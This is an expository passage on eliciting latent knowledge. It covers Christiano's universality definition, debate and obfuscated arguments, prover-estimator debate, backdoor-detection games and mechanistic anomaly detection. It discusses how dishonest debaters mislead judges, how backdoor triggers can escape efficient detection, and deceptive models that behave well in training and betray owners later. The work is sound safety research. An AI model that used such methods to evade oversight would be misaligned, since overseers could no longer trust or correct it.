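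The critic and the defender each use the standard that makes their own job harder. Let K₁, K₂ and K₃ be the sets of facts that a model knows under three rival definitions. The critic has to find a missed fact in K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ K₃, the facts the model knows under all three definitions. The defender has to cover K₁ ∪ K₂ ∪ K₃, the facts it knows under at least one.

Suppose the three definitions of knowledge are mutual information, extraction and use. Model B's factor counts as knowledge under all three, so a method that misses it has failed. Model C's factor counts under mutual information and use but not extraction, so missing it isn't enough to refute a method, but a method that misses it shouldn't be certified. An argument that ELK is impossible also has to meet the critic's standard, because it is meant to refute every method. If the argument relies on Model A, a defender can answer that the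 methods missed nothing the model knew.

If mutual information counted as a plausible definition of knowledge, the overseer would have to factor *N* just to match Model A, and the defender's task would be hopeless. Christiano avoids this by accepting only reasonable attributions, with the informal test that the attribution mustn't do the "hard work" itself. Attributing knowledge of the factor to Model A fails this test, much as interpreting a waterfall as playing chess does in Aaronson's example. Christiano says it isn't totally clear what counts as reasonable and calls this the biggest source of informality in his definition.

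Within that limit, Christiano thinks that crediting a system with too much knowledge does very little harm, because crazier beliefs are easier to compete with. In the discussion of *Towards formalizing universality*, a reader asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition. Christiano replied that we could attribute any fixed beliefs to it, including beliefs about which operations please God. These beliefs don't make the overseer's task harder, because nothing the program does makes them accurate. The overseer has trouble only when the system has done real work to get its beliefs right.

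Crediting a model with too much knowledge becomes a problem when the overseer then has to match a calculation that the model never did. This happens if we credit Model A with believing that the factor is 89 because we factored *N* ourselves. If we arbitrarily credit it with 83 instead, the overseer loses nothing by ignoring that belief. Christiano's test is meant to exclude attributions like the first, so he can be generous about the rest.

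Another reader objected that what a system believes depends on how we interpret its outputs, because the same outputs can imply different beliefs under different assumptions about how irrational the system is. This objection would be serious if an overseer had to find the one correct interpretation, but it is less serious if the overseer has to do well under every reasonable one. Somebody still has to decide which interpretations are reasonable.

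The two standards do conflict if people treat an unrefuted method as certified. Christiano and colleagues come close to this when they say that a method with no unambiguous failures may be good enough to deploy AI safely. Their main reason is that the questions that matter most for safety have clear answers as long as things are going well. If it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so a reporter doesn't need to be reliable in such borderline cases.

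That is a reason to tolerate unclear questions about the world, but not unclear questions about what the model knows. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor kept track of tampering the way Model C keeps its factor, in a form that its later steps could use but nobody else could read. Whether someone had tampered with the camera would be a clear question. Yet even with the diamond gone, a reporter that missed the tampering might escape refutation, because its defenders could argue that the predictor never knew about it.

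## Whether an overseer can match everything a model could be said to know

To certify an overseer, we need a way to compare what it believes with what the model can be said to believe. Christiano proposes one in *Towards formalizing universality*. He calls an overseer ascription universal if its stated beliefs are at least as well informed as any beliefs we could reasonably attribute to the system it oversees. He admits he has no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief, so he compares whole sets of beliefs without saying which count as knowledge.

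### Attributing beliefs to a program

The overseer answers questions, so we learn its beliefs by asking. If it says there are "probably" infinitely many twin primes, we attribute that belief to it. This rule would give wrong results for a person who lied or spoke only Spanish, but it suits an overseer because people can act only on the beliefs the overseer reports.

The system on the other side of the comparison may be any program, C, and Christiano allows many ways of attributing beliefs to it:

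- We can give C questions in some encoding and treat its outputs as answers, or ask which beliefs about hidden facts would explain those outputs.
- We can treat C as pursuing a goal, as with the chess program mentioned earlier, and ask which beliefs would make its choices sensible.
- We can ask how C's output depends on the facts, as with the program that outputs 1 for the prime number 113,327. If C(113327) would only probably have been 0 had the number been composite, then C knows that the number is probably prime.
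- We can apply any of these procedures to one part of C, or to C under one condition. A system that answers differently in English and in Spanish gets two sets of beliefs.

These procedures only define what the overseer has to match. Nobody has to be able to carry them out, so they are less demanding than an extractor that someone has to run.

### When one set of beliefs is better informed

We can't require the overseer to be more accurate about everything, because true information also makes some beliefs less accurate. Suppose a die has landed on 2 and we learn only that the number is even. We then raise our probability that the number is above 3 from one half to two thirds, although it isn't above 3.

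Christiano therefore judges the two sets of beliefs from a third point of view, which we can take to be our own. Let E[X] be our estimate of some quantity X, E₁[X] the overseer's estimate and E₂[X] the estimate attributed to the system. In our eyes, the overseer dominates the system if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable piece of information Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

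The left side is what we expect X to be after learning Φ. The right side is what we then expect the overseer's estimate of X to be. The overseer dominates if the two sides are always equal, so that whatever we learn about both parties' beliefs, we would still defer to the overseer.

For example, let X be 1 if someone has tampered with the SmartVault's camera and 0 otherwise. Suppose we learn that the overseer puts the probability of tampering at 0.2 and the predictor puts it at 0.9. The right side is then 0.2. If learning the predictor's estimate would move our own to 0.6, the left side is 0.6 and the condition fails, because we would learn something from the predictor's estimate that the overseer missed. The condition holds only if we would stay at 0.2, trusting the overseer to have already considered whatever led the predictor to 0.9.

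Roughly, Φ is suitable if we could confirm it from a finite number of the estimates, each known to limited precision. Christiano wants a restriction like this because X might be about the beliefs themselves. For example, if X were 1 exactly when the overseer's estimate of X was below one half, no estimate could be right.

The same outputs can pass or fail this test depending on how the program reached them. An overseer with "89" hard-coded as a guess gives the same answer as one that worked out the factor, but we would trust only the second.

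A reader objected that the condition fails if we know something the overseer doesn't. If we have just thought of the number 7 and the overseer's estimate is 5, the left side of the condition is 7 and the right side is 5. Christiano accepts that an overseer can satisfy the definition only if it knows every fact we know, so a debate judged by Alice isn't universal from our point of view unless we think Alice knows everything we do. He regards this dependence on a point of view as a flaw that a better definition might remove.

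The guarantee also covers only what we have reason to expect. If C designs a computer with a back door that would really work, a universal overseer will know about the back door. But C could still succeed by luck if it relies on an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be true. Christiano thinks this is good enough, since the worry about AI was that we had reason to expect something bad to happen.

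### How strong the overseer has to be

Since some programs have arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs, no single overseer can dominate them all. Christiano therefore matches each program C with its own overseer, A[C]. In the idealized version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. In the practical version, it can also use C as a hint. For example, if C trains a neural network, the overseer might be a debate between AI systems that share the network's weights and activations throughout training.

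Christiano wants the overseer, A[C], to be only slightly more powerful than the system, C. He compares it to a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program with a modest slowdown. The overseer has a similar advantage because it can follow C's reasoning without discovering it. If C reached a conclusion by a series of deductions, the overseer can check that the starting assumptions fit the training data and then repeat the deductions. In the discussion, Christiano says he wants procedures with a budget of k × *n* that dominate procedures with a budget of *n*, for some constant k. If k were 2, the overseer would need twice the system's budget, however large the system was. An overseer that needed exponentially more computing power than the system would soon be useless.

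Under the dominance condition, arbitrary extra beliefs don't make the overseer's task harder. If we credit Model A with believing that the factor is 83, learning about this belief gives us no information about the true factor, so neither side of the equation changes. But if we factor *N* ourselves and credit Model A with the result, learning about the belief moves the left side to 89. An overseer slightly stronger than Model A can't factor a number of realistic size, so its own estimate doesn't change and the condition fails.

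Christiano's proviso about "hard work" excludes the second kind of attribution, so the definition does include a computational limit, though it seemed to have none. The limit has to distinguish work that C did from work that the attribution procedure did. It can't simply require the procedure to be efficient, because Christiano allows procedures that nobody could carry out. Two of his examples show how difficult the distinction is to draw.

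### A simulated room and a strange forecaster

In the first example, C predicts events in a room by simulating every atom in it. The room contains two people, Alice and Bob, but the simulation has no variable for Alice's mood. Christiano says the vagueness of "reasonable" is a problem for this example, then assumes that some reasonable procedure would attribute extensive beliefs about both people to the simulation.

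Some of these attributions seem fair. Getting from the atoms to "Alice is frowning" takes a lot of processing, but a program that can recognize a frown couldn't have predicted one on its own, so the prediction came from the simulation. But if the simulation covers only the next minute, we can't credit it with a belief about what Alice will say in an hour, because someone would have to run it 60 times as long. The simulated atoms also determine the factors of a number *N* that Bob has written on a piece of paper, but the simulation hasn't computed them.

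To match the fair attributions, the overseer needs what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, a rule that connects the atoms to facts about people. The overseer would have to search for a rule that explains known facts about the room. Christiano hopes this search wouldn't be much harder than the one that found the physics.

The second example is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a table of numbers. Each row and column stands for a yes-or-no fact, although nobody has labelled them. The entry in row *i* and column *j* acts as the probability that facts *i* and *j* are both true, so an entry on the diagonal acts as the probability of a single fact. The entries have to obey rules. For example, if facts 1 and 2 together imply fact 3, facts 1 and 2 can't be more likely to hold together than facts 1 and 3. Among the tables that obey the rules, the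 program picks the one with the largest determinant, a number calculated from all the entries, and reads its forecast from the top left corner.

A table with two facts shows how this works. Let the first be that the market will rise, with unknown probability p, and let the second be something already known to be true. The second fact has probability 1, so the probability of both is also p:

| | Market rises | Known fact |
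|---|---|---|
| Market rises | p | p |
| Known fact | p | 1 |

The determinant is p × 1 − p × p, which is largest when p is one half. With no other information, the program therefore forecasts a 50% chance. A larger table would contain many other probabilities, perhaps including one for a bank failure that nobody had asked about.

Labelling the rows takes much less work than finding the numbers, so these probabilities seem to count as the program's beliefs under the test. But the overseer still has to find the labels. It can learn from experience that the forecasts are good, while Christiano says recovering and interpreting the rest of the table is the hard part. A mathematical argument for the method might exist, but it could be much harder to find than the method itself.

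He suggests that the right labels would stand out because they explain both why the entries obey those particular rules and why the forecasts succeed. He calls this discussion pretty speculative. Of the systems he considers, he worries most about opaque ones like this that "just work".

The forecaster shows that the proviso is ambiguous. If "hard work" means only applying a translation that someone already has, then Model D knows its factor before the key arrives, because anyone with the key could decrypt the stored copy almost instantly. If it also means finding the translation, then Model D doesn't know its factor, but neither does Model C, whose scrambled factor nobody can feasibly recover. The proviso rules out Model A on either reading, but it doesn't settle cases where a system holds a fact in a form that others can't read.

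The practical version of universality partly avoids this problem for Model C. An overseer that can use C as a hint can run Model C on any message and see what it does. The overseer might therefore match everything Model C believes about the messages without learning the factor.

### Debate as the overseer

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a form of oversight that might be strong enough to match what a model knows. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that each system would expose the other's mistakes, so that the person could reach the right answer to a question too hard to judge alone.

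In a recursive debate, one debater supports a claim by dividing it into smaller claims, the other picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until a person can check what is left. If an argument has about a million steps, 20 rounds of halving leave a single step. The person never reads the rest, but a debater who knows where the error is can lead them to it. This is useful because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a computation that is short when an AI judges each step may be far too long to write out in steps that a person can judge.

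In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described the aim as learning anything that a model knows. They count a model as knowing an answer if it can find the answer efficiently, so they do not aim to extract Model A's factor. Early theoretical results showed that an efficient judge can settle questions whose full proofs are exponentially long if the debaters have unlimited computing power. But these results assume that an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument.

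### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found that this assumption often fails. Their simplest example is a debate about whether a very large number has any prime factors, which we can adapt to *N*. Efficient tests show that *N* is composite without finding its factors, so both debaters know that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that *N* is prime, divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 100 equally likely ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that exactly one of these 100 claims is false, but can't say which one without factoring *N*.

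Checking one of the 100 claims at random finds the flaw 1% of the time. Each claim is too big for a person to check directly, so the dishonest debater divides it into another 100. After three rounds of random choices, the chance of reaching the flaw is one in a million.

The judge can't reject every argument that might contain a hidden flaw, because an honest argument may look the same. A dishonest opponent can say that one of the honest argument's 100 steps must be wrong without saying which. In the table, the judge initially considers an argument equally likely to be sound or to have one flawed step out of its 100, then checks some of the steps and finds nothing wrong with them.

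| Different steps checked | Chance of missing a flaw, if there is one | Judge's confidence that the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50.3% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 90 | 10% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 0% | 100% |

The judge has to check nearly everything to become confident, which removes the advantage of having a debate.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the example with prime numbers would defeat a real debate, since the honest debater could explain why finding factors is much harder than following a proof that a number is composite. Their stronger evidence comes from debates between people about physics problems. As far as they could tell, someone could construct a false argument of this kind for every problem they had studied, and it wouldn't look distinctive to the judge. Honest arguments were often long and fragile too, and in some, the judge needed to be at least 99% sure of individual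 steps to favour the honest side.

Barnes and Christiano trace the problem to how experts know things. A physicist may be sure of an answer because of concepts and instincts developed over many problems, but an argument that a layperson could follow would have a completely different structure, and the physicist's instincts may not help find a flaw in it. One reader suggested debating whether the opponent's argument is suspicious. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step, but feared that the honest debater's only reason might be that one approach feels messier than another.

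They concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify. These are the problems in the complexity class MA, whose proofs are short enough to write out in full and can be checked efficiently with the help of random choices. The safety plan in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the requirements for debate to work.

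Excluding hard-to-extract facts from the definition of knowledge doesn't keep them out of oversight, because a dishonest system can make an easy question appear to depend on them. In this debate, the only question was whether *N* is prime, which both debaters can answer easily. But a dishonest debater can make the answer appear to depend on a factor that neither of them knows, and that overseers might reasonably decide they needn't extract.

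### A debate about probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, answers the question and divides its argument into claims. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the statement in dispute is true.
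2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the statement into smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false claims. The prover gains if these new probabilities differ from the earlier one in the direction it named, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
4. The prover picks one of the claims, and the process repeats with that claim.
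5. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

In the example with 100 ranges, the estimator can assign probability 1 to exactly one claim being false, with each claim equally likely to be the false one. Each claim is then 99% likely to be true, but the probability that all 100 are true is zero, which is consistent with the estimate that *N* isn't prime. If the prover picks a claim and argues that 99% is too low, and the judge can settle the matter, the prover gains 0.01 if the claim is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. If the prover chooses the claim at random, its expected gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, so the estimator doesn't lose on average, even though it can't identify the false claim.

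An estimator could use the same numbers to reject an honest argument. If all 100 claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, an estimator that gives each claim a 99% probability of being true and the conclusion 0% is one percentage point off on each claim but completely wrong about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need an assumption called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Here the estimator gives each claim a 1/100 probability of being wrong and the conclusion a probability of 1, so ρ has to be 100.

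Arguments that combine many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and eight out of twelve do. Someone would have to overturn two of the eight to make the claim false. If they choose the two at random, each supporting study has a one in four chance of being overturned, while the claim fails every time, so ρ is 4.

The second assumption is that the prover can correctly answer every claim in its own argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as the prover "in some sense" knowing the answer. Under these assumptions, an honest prover in a debate with *d* rounds earns on average at least

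1 / ρᵈ⁺¹

on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits its average payoff to

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the honest prover earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. A prover that is right 80% of the time earns at most about 0.0031 plus η, so if η is small enough, training should favour honesty. This limit doesn't require stability. A false argument loses even if it is unstable, but so may a true argument that nobody can put in a stable form.

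The method does not save work when every step of an argument matters. Repeatedly halving an argument of 100 such steps takes seven rounds, with ρ = 2 in each. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. Here that is 2⁷ = 128, more than the number of steps. Dividing the argument into more parts per round requires a much larger estimator, because its size grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims, about a billion for ten, and about 10⁹⁰ for a hundred. The example with 100 ranges therefore illustrates the idea, but a real debate would have to divide them over several rounds.

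The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that anyone can find it. It builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say nobody could run this procedure, because obtaining those answers would take exponential computation. Training would have to find the estimator another way. Cryptographers' extractors can have the same problem.

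The guarantee also holds on average across questions, so a judge may still reward the wrong answer to a particular one. An earlier version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the paper's six authors found and fixed.

Model C shows how this kind of debate differs from both extraction and use. It can't debate the value of its factor, since it can't state the number, but it may be able to prove what an encrypted message says. If the encryption involves no random choices, anyone can encrypt the claimed text with *N* and check whether the result matches the message. An overseer could then learn what Model C was told to do without learning its factor.

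### What later work has found

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a protocol that is simpler to run and analyse than prover-estimator debate. It lists the older protocol's average-case guarantee and weaker notion of equilibrium (a state where neither debater can do better by changing strategy) as limitations. But the new protocol handles exactly the same class of stable problems, so it doesn't help with true arguments that can't be made stable.

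The most direct experiment was less encouraging than the theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou present what they call the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with language models. They trained models with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, on reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers. They took care to match the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still report misaligned incentives.

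Other forms of debate have done better on questions with known answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares two ways of training models on mathematics with another language model as the judge. When a single model trained directly on the judge's ratings, the ratings kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked, then fell. With debate, accuracy and ratings rose together. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compare debate with consultancy, where one AI advises the judge without an opponent, on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped only when the weaker judge was above a certain level of ability.

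These experiments suggest that debate can make a judge harder to fool. They are weaker evidence about whether debate can extract everything a model knows, because researchers could check every answer and the tests didn't require finding out what the models knew.

### Information that training can't reach

Even without obfuscated arguments, debate would mainly cover knowledge that someone can justify step by step. Barnes and Christiano distinguish this from knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data. For example, a model may correctly predict that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, with no justification beyond the vast number of examples it learned from and its record of accurate predictions.

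Christiano calls information accessible if training can get a model to report it, and he describes two ways to do this. The first is to check the model's answers directly. For example, we can train a model to predict what Alice will say because we can wait and hear what she says. The second is transfer, where the simplest model that gives us answers we can check also gives us answers we can't check. A model trained to predict the next day might also predict the next month correctly, though Christiano isn't sure it would.

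Both routes may fail to reveal what Alice is thinking. A model might represent her thoughts in detail because they help predict her words, but nobody can check a report of them, and producing one takes extra machinery that the prediction task doesn't require. Training the model to give plausible answers could produce one that outputs whatever its trainers will rate highly, much like the SmartVault's human simulator.

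Christiano therefore doubted that debate alone could solve the problem, and he had the same doubt about amplification. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by dividing it among AI assistants, and a new assistant then learns to give the combined answer directly. If the assistants never put some piece of knowledge into their answers, the new assistant won't learn to report it. He didn't think any other approach he knew of did better on this problem, and he still considered amplification the best concrete strategy available when he wrote.

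Inaccessible information can be computationally easy to find. The model may already use it all the time, and translating it into words may be easy for anyone who knows how. The factor of *N*, by contrast, may be impossible to find in practice. It still counts as accessible, even though Model A can't produce it, because anyone can check a proposed factor by division. Trainers could reward Model B for stating its factor and be sure the answer was right. They would have no such check on a report about Alice's thoughts, or about what happened to the diamond while the camera showed a perfect picture.

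## Whether worst-case guarantees need facts that are hard to extract

Christiano and colleagues want a guarantee that holds for every model training could produce. Nobody has ruled out that training could produce something like Model C, which acts on a factor that no feasible inspection can recover. If an oversight method is allowed to ignore such facts, its guarantee isn't worst-case, but a method that has to cover them may be impossible to build.

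To reject a plan, overseers might only need to know that the model was relying on something unusual, not the fact itself. Research on backdoors suggests that even detecting such reliance can be computationally hard.

### Recognizing a trigger

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when it receives a secret trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask under what conditions a defender can recognize the trigger as it arrives. They turn the question into a game between an attacker and a defender, using functions that take *n* bits and output 0 or 1. The functions all come from a class that both players know, such as those computed by circuits up to a certain size.

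1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a second function f\* from the class. It must disagree with f on x\*, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f\* with x\*. The defender can read the function's complete description and has to say which pair it is.

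Guessing wins half the time. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The defender has a chance only because the attacker chooses f before seeing the trigger, x\*. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew x\* in advance could choose an f that outputs 1 on x\*, and an f\* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on one random input, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it was.

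The defender also sees the suspicious input, because earlier cryptographic work had shown that some backdoors are undetectable to any efficient defender who has only the model.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class, *d*. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function matching every possible pattern of outputs. The best achievable probability of winning is

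max(1/2, 1 − Θ(*d*ε))

where Θ(*d*ε) means a quantity proportional to *d*ε, up to constant factors. The defender can get this close to certainty by checking what the function "should" do. They run it on a small random sample of inputs and use the results to predict its output on the suspicious one. A small sample will probably miss every input where f and f\* disagree, so the prediction reflects f even if the defender is holding f\*. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote differs from the function's actual output. If *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million, this method wins at least 98% of the time.

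Making the predictions takes exponential time in general. If an efficient method can learn the class from examples, the defender can use that instead. But for circuits of polynomial size, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist. This holds even if f and f\* disagree on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win that game, because ε shrinks exponentially with *n* while the VC dimension grows only polynomially. The efficient defender therefore has all the information it needs but too little computing power to use it.

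The backdoored circuit therefore has something in common with Model C. Its output depends on whether the input is the trigger, so it uses that fact, but nobody can efficiently tell that it does, even when given both the circuit and the trigger.

Simpler classes are easier to defend. A decision tree reads one input bit, uses its value to choose the next bit, and continues until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, marked 0 or 1. For trees with polynomially many leaves and uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to count the bits the tree read and raise the alarm if there were too many.

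To see why, suppose f reads *a* bits of the trigger and f\* reads *b*. The two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on all those bits, or at least 1/2^(*a*+*b*) of all inputs. If the attacker may change the output on only 1/2⁶⁰ of inputs, then *a* + *b* must be at least 60. But in a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input reaches a leaf 30 or more steps down is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. So f almost certainly read fewer than 30 bits of the trigger, in which case f\* must have read more than 30.

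Whether a worst-case guarantee is attainable thus depends on which models it must cover. Large neural networks can imitate circuits, but training may produce only some of the possible networks. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, though they find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in some informal sense. They also point out a flaw in the comparison with a deceptive AI, which behaves well in training and badly when it detects that training is over. Nobody picks such a model's trigger at random, so a defence that relies on a random trigger may not work against it.

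### Leaving out what the model can't tell apart

A guarantee would be easier to meet if it left out any fact that the model itself couldn't distinguish from its opposite. Christiano considers this in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, using a test for prime numbers as his example.

The Fermat test takes a number *n*, picks a smaller number *a*, and checks whether *a*ⁿ leaves a remainder of *a* when divided by *n*. Primes always pass, and most composite numbers soon fail. For example, 559 = 13 × 43 fails with *a* = 2. But 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes for every *a*. If a prime *p* doesn't divide *a*, then *a*ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For 3, 11 and 17, *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and 560 is a multiple of all three. So if *a* shares no factor with 561, *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, 11 or 17, and therefore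 also by 561, which means *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves a remainder of *a*. The other values of *a* pass too. Composite numbers that pass for every *a* are called Carmichael numbers.

Suppose someone who has only this test looks for a number above 3 that always passes and whose digits add up to a multiple of 3. Every such number is divisible by 3 and therefore not prime, so the search can find only Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561.

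The SmartVault could fail in the same way. A safe diamond and a tampered camera both produce a good video, so if tampering is much easier than protecting the diamond, the search for good videos will mostly find tampering. If no efficient test separates the two, the predictor in some sense doesn't know which it is predicting, so it couldn't answer honestly even if training rewarded honest answers.

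If only facts the model could tell apart count as knowledge, this isn't a failure to elicit knowledge. Christiano is reluctant to accept that excuse, because the system would still be producing clever plans that take power away from people. He worries that as long as "knowledge" is so vague, researchers could use the term to explain away any failure they don't understand.

Christiano would prefer to show that the situation can't arise, because any two sufficiently different mechanisms can be told apart efficiently. Primes and Carmichael numbers, for example, can be told apart this way. Modulo a prime, only 1 and −1 have a square equal to 1. But 2¹⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 561, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 can't be prime. The Rabin–Miller test looks for this kind of evidence. When he wrote the post, Christiano had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms without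 a known efficient test. Even so, he put the chance at only about 20% that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. The claim covers every possible circuit, so a failure to find counterexamples is weak evidence for it.

A good test may also exist but be hard to find. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they had better primality tests, and there is no obvious way to turn it into one of those automatically. The backdoor game is an extreme case, in which a very short program could recognize the trigger by comparing each input with x\*, but the defender has no efficient way to work out that program from f\*.

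This limits how much the exclusion can achieve. It removes from the guarantee both Model A's factor and tampering that resembles a Carmichael number. It doesn't remove Model C's factor, because Model C can easily distinguish messages that order different actions, even though outsiders can't.

Christiano also suggests stating the exclusion as an explicit, checkable assumption. Researchers would define what it means for an AI to "know what's going on", design a method that works for such systems, and then monitor whether a given system qualifies, for instance by tracking how hard certain questions are for it. Another of his fallbacks is to protect the sensors so well that tampering is harder than the task. He is uneasy about relying on this because the most capable systems would still tamper if they could, and only the defenders' physical advantage would stop them.

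### Noticing an unusual reason

An overseer might be able to tell that something is wrong without learning what it is. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with situations in which people are sure that the diamond appeared on camera because it was really there. Researchers would find an explanation, based on the model's weights, of why the model predicts a diamond in these situations. They would then check whether the same explanation accounts for the model's prediction for each new plan. If it doesn't, they can reject the plan.

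Let f(x) measure how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted situations. For a new input x\*, the method has to work out how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] the normal explanation accounts for.

Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but the normal explanation, that light keeps reflecting off the same stable object, is no longer true. Even a copy that matched the diamond atom for atom wouldn't fit that explanation. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but the swap was an enormous disturbance that somebody had carefully planned.

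This approach seems well suited to Model D. If the key never appears in the trusted situations, then when it does arrive, the stored copy of the factor affects the model's behaviour for the first time. An overseer who noticed this change could stop the model without decrypting anything. Model C is harder to catch. If the trusted situations include encrypted messages with harmless instructions, then the normal explanation of the model's behaviour is that it decrypts messages and obeys them, and this explanation also covers messages with harmful instructions.

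Researchers at the Alignment Research Center proposed backdoor detection as a test of the method, in which the defender commits to an algorithm before the attacker moves. The later result about circuits shows that, under its cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm passes this test for every circuit. A detector may still have to solve a problem as infeasible as extracting the hidden fact, even though it doesn't have to extract the fact itself.

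The defence for decision trees detects triggers by looking at how a model computes its output, but extending it isn't straightforward. In a logical formula, looking for parts that receive rare combinations of inputs wouldn't catch every trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues describe a formula that differs from a simple one on a single input, although each of its parts receives every combination at least one-eighth of the time. They suggest that rewriting the formula before inspecting it might help.

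The method also has to distinguish tampering from harmless novelty. The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there who is sceptical of its plans. In one of his examples, a thief sends a swarm of microscopic robots to take the diamond. The vault's AI shoots them down with its own swarm, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. Nothing like this happened in the trusted situations, so it is hard to say whether the diamond stayed for the usual reason. A detector strict enough to catch every kind of tampering would probably raise the alarm here.

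Matolcsi describes one idea for telling a tampering plan from an honest one, which is to consider what the cameras would show if we left out half the plan's steps. If the plan was tampering, one camera might show a diamond and another an empty pedestal, whereas if it was honest, the diamond might be lost but the cameras would still agree. But thieves can attack cameras too. If the AI's honest plan is to defend every camera, carrying out half of it would leave half the cameras open to the thief, and the pictures would conflict.

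He also doubts that the method would catch a model that always does whatever gains it the most power. Such a model might behave well in training and betray its owners later for the same underlying reason. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher giving his personal view writes that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it has mostly been set aside for now.

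### Following the training process

The defender in the backdoor game sees only the finished function, but an AI system's developers can also watch its training. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues point out that a defender could easily detect the trigger in the researchers' backdoored circuit if given a secret used to build it. They think access to the training process might similarly be enough to detect a trained model's trigger, even if the finished model is obfuscated.

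*A Mike's-Eye View* treats hard-to-extract facts as essential to worst-case guarantees. It argues that if someone could obfuscate a model's weights, the usual analysis of the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. It therefore proposes recording each new piece of structure as training adds it to the network.

This would work for versions of Model C in which training found the factor first and scrambled it later, because a complete record of training would contain the factor in plain form. But training might also reach the scrambled form directly, or copy it from an obfuscated program in the training data, in which case the record would be no more readable than the finished model.

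The plan also depends on being able to explain whatever training finds, without using much more computation than it took to find it. Eric Neyman's conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes part of this hope precise. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, we would expect an explanation, even if nobody could prove it.

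The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can also run backwards. Each circuit C turns 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and a circuit that shuffled all its inputs at random would send each of them to such an output with probability about 1/2ⁿ. The chance that none of them ends up there is therefore roughly

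(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

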